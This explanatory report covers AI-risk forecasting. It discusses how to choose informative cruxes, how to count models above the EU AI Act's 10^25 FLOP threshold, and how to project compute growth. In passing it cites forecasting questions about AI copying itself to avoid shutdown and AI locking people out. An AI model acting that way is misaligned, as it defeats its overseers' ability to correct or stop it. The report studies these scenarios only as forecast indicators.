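| Experts agree by 2030 that someone could make an extinction-level pathogen fairly cheaply | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
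| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platform | 0.28% | Not rated |
| AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from humans, before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Human brain emulation is the first route to human-level digital intelligence | Platform | 0.23% | Not rated |
| No AI by 2070 is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |

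### Testing the result

The question about AI locking people out ranked first for 2030 because of one superforecaster's answer. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their total extinction estimate therefore came from scenarios in which the event happens, so the question scored 25%. Without that answer, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The interview questions for 2030 would still score several times higher than the platform questions, but a different question would rank first. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant in either group.

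The ratings were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick scores and the careful scores they gave two months later was only 0.03. All of them gave the revenue question a zero in the quick round, but it ranked second in the careful round. The short time allowed in the quick round, a minute, may explain some of the difference, as may the researchers' rewording of some questions between rounds. Scores for questions about later dates were much steadier, with an overall correlation of 0.99, although scores for the lower-ranked questions among them were not.

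Even the direction of an update can depend on the details. A reader of the study's summary asked why AI locking people out should make extinction more likely, when the scare might push governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only a handful of experts had rated the question, and that in another of its studies, a similar group would become less worried if a series of accidents killed many people.

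*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* also puts the low scores in perspective. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Even a well-chosen indicator is therefore unlikely to settle an argument about AI risk on its own.

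Human extinction by 2100 is also an unusual target. The question of whether the United States will legally limit computing capacity by 2050 scored only 0.13%, but it could be the main unknown for an official planning chip policy. Rosenberg and colleagues found that AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes for catastrophe, but a finance ministry still needs to forecast them. The interview method could work for other targets, though the questions that scored highest for extinction may not be the most useful ones there. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison favoured the interviews, because the people who wrote the platform questions weren't trying to predict extinction.

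The most basic limitation is that the weights were the forecasters' own beliefs, so a high score means they expect to change their minds a lot. Nobody can yet check whether they will or should. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the forecasters again as the 2030 questions resolve. A larger crowd can already forecast the ultimate question and four of the winners in Metaculus' public series *Conditional Trees* (2024).

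Dai and colleagues use prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, instead of stated beliefs. They gave eight AI models 293 questions and asked for one crux on each that would resolve within a 30-day window. They compared the betting price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with the price in the 24 hours after. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for moments picked at random. Prices also move for other reasons, so even random moments score above zero. The method also needs an actively traded market, so it suits questions about elections and interest rates far better than questions about the end of the century.

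The conditional trees study is reasonable evidence that asking experts for informative questions works better than borrowing popular ones, but weak evidence about which question is best.

### Cost, timing, gaming and overlap

Even a high-scoring quantity is worth tracking only if the measurement is worth more than it costs, so the ministry should not spend 2 million euros a year on tests worth 1.5 million. Finding good quantities also takes time. Careful ratings of all 75 questions would have taken the eight superforecasters about 200 hours, so McCaslin and colleagues screened the questions with a quick round first. That round eliminated the question about a million deaths, which later came first after the researchers put it back. They had ranked questions by the median answer, which hides a question that matters enormously to one person. They recommend that future studies write only one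 or two questions per interview.

An answer also has to arrive in time to inform the decision. If the institute's report has a 50% chance of arriving after the ministry must commit its budget, its value falls from 1.5 million to 0.75 million. The most informative answers often come late. The concerned experts scored questions for 2050 to 2070 at 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for questions for 2030. The superforecasters' favourite question has a similar problem, since a government that waited for AI to kill a million people would act far too late.

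Some indicators stop working once companies have a reason to influence them. A developer that wants to avoid the EU's extra duties could stop training just short of 10^25 FLOP and rely on improvements that need little extra compute. Developers could also hide dangerous results from the testing institute. If they hid half of them, the chance of an alarming report would fall from 30% to 15%, and the report's value to the ministry would halve to 0.75 million. Mutual information would fall by more than half, from 0.031 to 0.012 bits. The chance of an attack when there is no alarming report would rise from 5.7% to 8.2%, so the lack of one would be less reassuring. An indicator that an outsider can measure without the company's help may be a better choice even if it scores slightly lower.

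Finally, a new quantity should add information beyond what the team already tracks. If two indicators always move together, the second adds nothing once the team knows the first. This overlap is hard to judge from separate scores. The superforecasters' average answers implied that four of the winning events would multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Applying all four multipliers to a risk of 0.25% gives an impossible probability of about 350%. When McCaslin and colleagues asked about all four events at once, the answer was a 10.7-fold increase. Part of the difference comes from averaging a few extreme answers, but the events also overlap heavily. Asking about combinations works better, though even four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations.

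A less obvious mistake is to choose a quantity that overlaps with the outcome itself. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends banning any crux whose measurement overlaps with the ultimate question. Otherwise, the most informative question about whether a law will pass might be whether it passes with a large majority, which gives no advance warning.

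### Fixed measures or new cruxes

Suppose a team has chosen its quantities by these criteria. It still has to decide how long to keep them.

Tracking the same small set of quantities for years has large advantages. CSET's method of measuring departures from a trend needs a long series of past values. Asking the same question every year also builds up a base rate and enough resolved forecasts to check the team's calibration. Finally, a fixed list helps protect against the temptation, which every organisation faces, to drop an indicator just when its results become unwelcome.

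A fixed list of quantities can become outdated. The most popular AI questions in 2023 included whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether AI would produce a film on request. Both scored 0.00% with the superforecasters. The meaning of a measure can also change while its definition stays the same. As algorithms improve, 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Forecasters' beliefs change too. The superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in the first half of 2024, because two of them roughly quadrupled theirs. The platforms also lacked questions about most of what worried the interviewed experts. One of the researchers judged that existing questions fully or mostly covered only two of 31 suggestions about alignment.

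AI could make it much easier to keep looking for new cruxes, but simply asking a model to name them works badly. Reber and colleagues had models forecast 15 real-world events and 59 basketball games many times each, and recorded the factual points on which the forecasts disagreed. The cruxes that models named in advance had little relation to these points. The test on real-world events was partly unfair, because the models had to name cruxes without the search results that the forecasts later used. But they also did poorly on the basketball games, where they had the same scouting reports as the forecasts. Comparing many finished forecasts worked much better, and about a dozen were enough to find most of the cruxes for a real-world event. The models in both papers are no longer the strongest available, and Dai and colleagues found that a model's score for finding cruxes correlated closely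 with its general ability, so newer models may do better.

The best reason to change the list slowly is that the ratings are unstable. If the same people's scores can change almost completely in two months, a team that always switches to the latest top scorer will mostly be responding to noise. The team would probably do better to keep most of its measures for several years and reserve one or two places for new cruxes. It should add a new crux only if the crux scores well with two separate groups some months apart and could change a decision that somebody has to make. When a new measure replaces an old one, the team should track both for a year, so that it can tell a change in the world from a change in what it is measuring.

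## Turning a quantity into something that can be measured and settled

The AI Office needs to know how many powerful models companies will offer in Europe, but nobody could settle a forecast of that because "powerful" has no agreed meaning. "The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP" is better because it has a unit and a threshold set in law. A forecaster would still need to know the date of the count, who does the counting, and how to treat unclear cases, such as a modified copy of a model already counted.

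Epoch AI produced the best-documented public count, and its researchers' method shows where a forecasting question about the count can go wrong.

### Finding the candidates

Epoch AI had no public register, so it first had to find models that might have crossed the threshold. It reviewed all recent releases from developers known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at other organisations in its database and at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

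To find models from lesser-known developers, it searched the results of standard tests, called benchmarks, for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the line. On Chinese leaderboards, it looked at every model that scored higher than models known to be just under the line.

Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had ample hardware, so Epoch AI judged that both models had probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models above that threshold.

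A search based largely on performance can miss expensive models that perform poorly. If a little-known company spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a mediocre model and didn't disclose the cost, nobody would have a reason to look at it.

### Calculating training compute directly

When a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, the calculation takes one line. The data consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total:

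training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, with data counted twice if the model passes through it twice. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

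Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts, and only the active ones belong in the formula. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Someone who used all 600 billion by mistake would get 5.4 × 10^25, well above it.

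The other direct method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that chips achieve in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 V100 chips for one day. A V100 has a rated speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in thirteen weeks would take 4,100 A100 chips at full rated speed, but between 8,200 and 13,700 at 30 to 50% utilisation.

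Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Other missing details can matter more. For MedBERT, a medical model, the developers didn't report which number format the chips used, and the format could change the estimate fourfold.

Companies have better information, and the Commission accepts either method from them if the estimate is within 30% of the true figure, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. But a company that used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could estimate 0.98 × 10^25 in good faith and conclude it was under the threshold. Six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have central estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing threshold rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, so a regulator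 also has to worry about estimates made in bad faith.

### Estimating compute from test scores

Many leading developers publish neither kind of information. For their language models, Epoch AI works backward from benchmark scores:

1. It collects scores for models with known training compute and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, that relates scores to compute.
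3. It finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the model's score.
4. It takes the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.

A simple curve of this kind is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. Solving for x gives

x = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

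On a made-up benchmark with m = 25 and k = 2, scores rise from 12% to 88% as compute grows from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. A model that scores 75% has x = 25 + 0.55, which corresponds to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Better algorithms let newer models reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to old models overestimates the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

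It tested the method by holding out models with known compute and estimating their compute as if it were unknown. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. It lists these seven results, and for the last three it held out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model held out | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error | Correct side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
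| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high | Yes |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low | Yes |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low | Yes |
| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high | No |
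| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high | Yes |

An average error of 2.2 is tolerable for a quantity that varies by many orders of magnitude. Counting the models above a threshold, however, requires placing each model on the correct side of it, and two of the seven estimates wrongly put a model above the threshold. Seven cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they give some reason to suspect that counts based on benchmarks are too high. The test also had to use models whose developers disclose their compute. Epoch AI applies the method to models from companies that don't, such as Anthropic and Google, and nobody outside those companies can check whether it works equally well for their models.

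### How many models there are

Epoch AI's list of 33 models has nine high-precision entries, 14 low-precision ones and ten speculative ones. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure, only an argument that the model must have exceeded the threshold. For example, Epoch AI includes OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because of its performance and the hardware OpenAI had by then.

Sorting models into "above" and "not above" also discards information. In its wider database, Epoch AI rates estimates as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning 90% confidence that they are within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the true value, respectively. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model with a "likely" estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP has a 37% chance of being below the threshold, and one with a "likely" estimate of 0.8 × 10^25 has a 44% chance of being above it.

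Adding up such probabilities gives an expected count. Suppose, with invented percentages, that the 33 listed models have an average 85% chance of being above the threshold, and the 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out have an average 25% chance. The expected count is then 28 + 5.5, or about 34. A total like this can be roughly right even when several individual entries are wrong.

The larger problem is that the list is old. In November 2026 the page still gave a count of 33, and its newest entries, such as Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, dated from mid-2025. The list omits xAI's Grok 4, although Epoch AI's own 2026 summary of its findings describes it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold. It also omits GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, though Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page features a September 2026 report on how fast such models respond. The true count must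 be well above 33, but nobody seems to have published a newer count using a comparable method.

Epoch AI is still collecting data and updated its database of more than 3,700 models on 24 November 2026, so a more likely explanation is that the estimates have become harder to make. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* page notes that its coverage depends on what companies and researchers make public. Most leading models now work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch AI doesn't use the benchmark method for these reasoning models because the extra work raises their scores.

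This is a serious problem for question writers. Suppose someone had asked in 2025 how many models Epoch AI's page would list at the end of October 2026. The answer would have been 33, and a forecaster who correctly expected dozens of new models would have scored badly.

### How the counting rules change the answer

Even with perfect information about training compute, people could disagree about what to count. Here are some reasonable rules applied to the same list:

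| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Add all 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out | 55 |
| Use the list as it stands | 33 |
| Leave out Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training | 32 |
| Leave out two models estimated at exactly 1.0 × 10^25 | 31 |
| Treat OpenAI's o1 and o3 as versions of GPT-4o | 31 |
| Leave out the three video models | 30 |
| Leave out five models from Chinese and Saudi developers | 28 |
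| Apply all five exclusions | 20 |
| Use only high-precision estimates | 9 |

Excluding the last rule, which few people would choose, the count ranges from 20 to 55 depending only on which rule is used. The high count is nearly three times the low one, about the same ratio as in Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of 2028. If the AI Office needed one official for every four models, a made-up ratio, it would need 5 officials under the low count and 14 under the high one.

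Two models at exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP are excluded because the Act applies to models trained with *more than* 10^25 FLOP, while Epoch AI lists models trained with *at least* that much. One of the two is Inflection-2, whose own developer reported the round number.

*Modified versions.* Epoch AI doesn't count variants of a listed model separately. For example, it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model in its projections of model counts, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are harder to classify because outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI built them on GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks the model they were built on was probably at least as capable as GPT-4o.

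According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so hardly any modified version would qualify. The rule is different for compressed versions, which developers make by training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) or by storing a model's parameters less precisely (quantisation). The compute of a compressed version includes the compute of the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 FLOP because they are small. If OpenAI distilled them from larger models, the Commission's rule could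 put them above that threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover text-to-video models, so a count meant for the AI Office should include Sora and Veo. The guidelines exclude models limited to narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or predicting the weather. A future weather model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would therefore count in a question about compute but not in one about the Office's workload.

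Epoch AI can count only models that somebody has disclosed. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act may also cover models that a company never releases. The European Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. The AI Office may therefore have to supervise models that no outside forecaster knows about.

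To exclude models not sold in the EU, the table leaves out five models based on their developers' nationality. This is a crude test, since a Chinese company can sell in Europe and an American one can choose not to. A better rule would check whether customers in the EU can access each model.

A model's legal category can also differ from the one its compute count implies. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law addresses, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use its power to designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, although this biology model was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

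The natural source for a question about the Office's workload is the Commission's list of models with systemic risk. Article 52(6) of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the Commission to publish this list and keep it up to date. But the same sentence protects trade secrets, so the public version could be incomplete.

The date used to count a model needs to be chosen as carefully as the source. A company might reserve its chips in January, pass 10^25 FLOP in June and release the model in December. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run. Counting models from that date would put some of them in an earlier year than counting from release. The Act also gives companies until 2 August 2027 to bring models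 that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Most of the models on Epoch AI's list qualify for this later deadline, so some of the work they create may reach the Office two years after their release.

### When compute stops tracking capability

A forecasting question can have unambiguous resolution rules and still measure the wrong thing. For example, the 10^25 FLOP threshold was meant to identify the most capable models, but training compute has become a weaker indicator of capability.

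The main reason is reasoning at run time, in which a model generates many answers and chooses the best, or works through a problem in thousands of small steps. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern already found in experiments, in which accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in run-time compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. This hundredfold gap is illustrative rather than measured, but even a tenfold gap could bring a model from well above the threshold to below it.

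Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without the cost of training a larger one from scratch. It also makes training compute harder to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for initial training and 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The Act counts cumulative compute, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the model is above the threshold. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so if it classed the second phase as fine-tuning, its main figure would be 8 × 10^24.

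Algorithms keep improving too. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of 8 to 216. Matching the performance of a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 might therefore take between 5 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026.

Benchmarks can't easily fill the gap because they saturate. Once the best models score close to 100%, the test no longer separates them. On the made-up curve from earlier, a rise from 50% to 51% increases the compute estimate by about 5%, while a rise from 97% to 98% increases it by about 60%. Near the top of the scale, a few badly worded test questions could therefore decide whether a model counts.

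Companies can also build a highly capable model without crossing a training-compute threshold. Ansari describes four techniques for this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model that is already trained, and spending more compute at run time. Rules that add up the compute behind every component can deal with most of the first three, but not with the fourth, which requires no extra training.

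Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that capability isn't the same as risk either, since other factors affect how much harm a model can do. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them, but the argument is sound.

### Why compute is still a good first filter

These weaknesses would make the threshold inadequate as the only way to identify dangerous models, but Heim and Koessler recommend it as a first filter, and it is hard to replace in that role. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present, partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that companies can calculate fairly easily. Run-time compute would be a poor substitute because it varies from one customer to the next. Ansari criticizes relying on training compute alone but also considers it useful for initial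 screening.

Mistakes in a first filter are also acceptable if someone can correct them later, as the Act's rules on contesting and designating models allow. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to raise the threshold and also to replace the metric when it no longer serves its purpose.

The number of models above the threshold is weakly linked to capability, and how much this matters depends on the decision. It hardly affects the AI Office's hiring, because the law gives the Office work for each of those models, however capable it is. It matters more to the health ministry that fears AI-assisted attacks on its hospitals, because criminals could use a small model that falls below the threshold but reasons for hours. The ministry should follow direct tests of hacking ability and treat the model count as background.

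### A checklist for writing a question

The answers below are for a question about the AI Office's workload at the end of 2027.

1. Who will use the answer, and for what? *The AI Office, to decide how many people to hire. The question should therefore count models that carry legal duties in the EU.*
2. What exactly is the unit? *One model with its own training run. Variants count separately only if the Commission lists them separately.*
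3. Where is the boundary? *More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, including reinforcement learning. A reported figure of exactly 10^25 does not count.*
4. Which source decides, and what happens if it fails? *The Commission's published list. If there is no list, or nobody has updated it for six months, three named experts count the models using developers' statements first and Epoch AI's estimates second.*
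5. What are the two dates? *The count covers models on the EU market on 31 December 2027. The organisers look it up on 30 June 2028, so that late disclosures can reach the source.*
6. What happens to uncertain estimates? *A model counts if the central estimate is above the threshold, whatever its confidence rating.*
7. What are the hard cases? *Video models count. Models used only inside a company count if the Commission lists them or the company discloses them. Models that the Commission designates below the threshold do not count, and neither do models that it has exempted. The organisers report both groups separately.*
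8. What if the rules change? *If the Commission raises the threshold, the question still uses 10^25, and the organisers open a second question for the new line.*
9. Do the rules work on a past case? *Two people apply them separately to the models available at the end of 2024. If their counts differ, the organisers rewrite the rules before anyone makes a forecast.*

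## Projecting compute and the number of regulated models

Once a team has fixed its counting rules, it must forecast how many models will meet them in two or three years. That depends on how much computing power the world will have, how much of it companies will use for training, and whether they will train a few very large models or many medium-sized ones. This last factor matters more than the growth of compute, which gets most of the attention.

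### Extending a trend

Training compute grows by multiplication rather than addition, so analysts fit its growth on a logarithmic scale. They take the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute, plot it against the release date, and find the straight line closest to the points:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × years

A slope of b means that compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year, so a slope of 0.6 is about fourfold annual growth and a slope of 0.7 is about fivefold. Fitting the line to the logarithm of compute keeps the two or three largest recent models from almost entirely determining it, because a model at twice the trend has the same effect on the line whether it took 10^20 or 10^26 FLOP.

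The difference between fourfold and fivefold growth sounds minor, but over three years fourfold growth multiplies compute by 64 and fivefold growth by 125.

The choice of data can change the rate by much more than that. In 2024, Epoch AI found that compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at release. Adding two versions of AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that was unusually large for its time, lowered the figure to 3.3. An analyst with data only from before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in mid-2020 would have found 3.2-fold growth among notable models and 6.9-fold growth among the largest ones. After three years, projections based on those two rates would differ by a factor of ten.

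Extrapolating from GPT-3's training compute at fourfold annual growth gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, and fivefold growth gives 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra is 5 × 10^25, which falls between the two. But Epoch AI settled on a growth rate of "four to five" times a year after Gemini Ultra came out, so the match is evidence that the trend was steady, not that anyone could have predicted it.

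### How fast compute is growing now

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. This is consistent with the same dashboard's figures for training costs, which rise 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar, which rises 1.49-fold a year. Multiplied together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year.

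Total AI compute is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. Its newest figure, in *Data Insights*, is 2.6-fold growth in a year.

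The largest training runs have therefore been growing about twice as fast as the world's supply of compute. This was possible because developers trained models for longer and the leading companies took a larger share of the chips, but neither trend can continue indefinitely.

The fivefold figure may also be out of date, since Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Six years of growth from that level gives 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026 at fourfold a year, or 4.7 × 10^27 at fivefold. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Either growth has slowed or companies have trained much larger models without disclosing it.

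Existing hardware could support a training run about ten times the size of Grok 4's. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 10^15 FLOP per second per H100 and 40% utilisation, the site could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. It is less clear whether anyone would give a whole site to one run for that long, because developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

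### What could slow it down

The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It expects runs to reach nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029) and considers longer ones uneconomic. If run length stops growing and no other source of growth makes up the difference, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share will reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the world's total.

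Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and this spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Once the leading developers can no longer gain share, fourfold annual growth in compute would require capital spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

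*Construction.* A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the giant sites of 2028 must already be planned or under construction. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace it would pass 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, the largest future site that Epoch AI names, should have 3.7 million by then. This suggests slower growth, although companies can get more computing power for training by using several sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at one site is growing more slowly than the record for computing power, doubling every ten months.

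### Building a growth rate from its parts

A fitted trend gives no warning of any of these limits, whereas a model of the causes can. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, built one for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and split growth into three factors:

- *Chip efficiency*, or performance for a given area of chip, rises 1.35-fold a year.
- *Chip production* rises 1.65-fold. The bottlenecks are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors. Dean expects raw capacity for both to double each year, but harder manufacturing takes some of that back.
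- *The leading company's share* of the world's AI compute rises 1.5-fold.

The world's stock of compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.35 × 1.65, which Dean rounds to 2.25, and the leading company's compute grows by a factor of 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4.

Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so Dean's first forecast was close, but partly by luck. Epoch AI thinks the stock tripled that year, whereas Dean expected it to slightly more than double from a higher starting point.

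Dean expects that after 2027 a shortage of silicon wafers will cut growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, projects that growth in total compute will fall from around 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

### From compute to a number of models

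Kumar and Manning, whose forecast for 2028 supplied the staffing example for the AI Office, needed a growth rate for all AI compute. They had two candidates: Dean's 3.4, and the 6.3-fold growth in total training compute that they found in Epoch AI's database of notable models for 2017 to 2023. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

The weights are a judgement, as they acknowledge. One input is also wrong, because Dean's 3.4 is the annual growth factor for the leading company, while the factor for the world is 2.25. Using 2.25 would lower the average to about 3.3 and, after four years of growth, make projected total compute in 2028 about 2.5 times smaller. The error matters less than this difference suggests, because most models above 10^25 FLOP come from leading developers, whose compute has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI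 Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

With a growth rate in hand, Kumar and Manning took these steps for each year:

1. Multiply the previous year's total AI compute by about 4.1.
2. Set aside part of it for training models that companies will release: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, serving customers and other uses.
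3. Give the largest training run between 5% and 50% of the training compute, with a middle value of about 16%. In 2020, GPT-3 took 46% of the total in the database. In 2022, the largest model took 15%.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total. About 90% therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, 9% to the next band down, 0.9% to the one below that, and so on.
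5. Fill each band with randomly chosen models until its compute runs out, then count the models above each threshold.

They ran this 1,000 times, each time drawing new values for the growth rate, the largest run's share and the split across sizes. The forecast is the median of the 1,000 counts, with a 90% interval that leaves out the lowest 50 and the highest 50.

Step 4 has a convenient consequence. If models ten times as large get ten times as much compute in total, and each costs ten times as much, every size band contains the same number of models. In the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, that number is about 15 a year. So a rough formula for the new models above a threshold in a given year is

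new models ≈ 15 × log₁₀(largest run / threshold)

The largest model of 2024 in their data is GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or a tenth of that year's total. The total was therefore about 3.8 × 10^26, and the rest follows from the growth rate and the training shares:

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest run, at 16% | Factors of ten above 10^25 | New models by the formula | Rise in Kumar and Manning's median |
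|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 21 | 22 |
| 2026 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2.0 | 30 | 32 |
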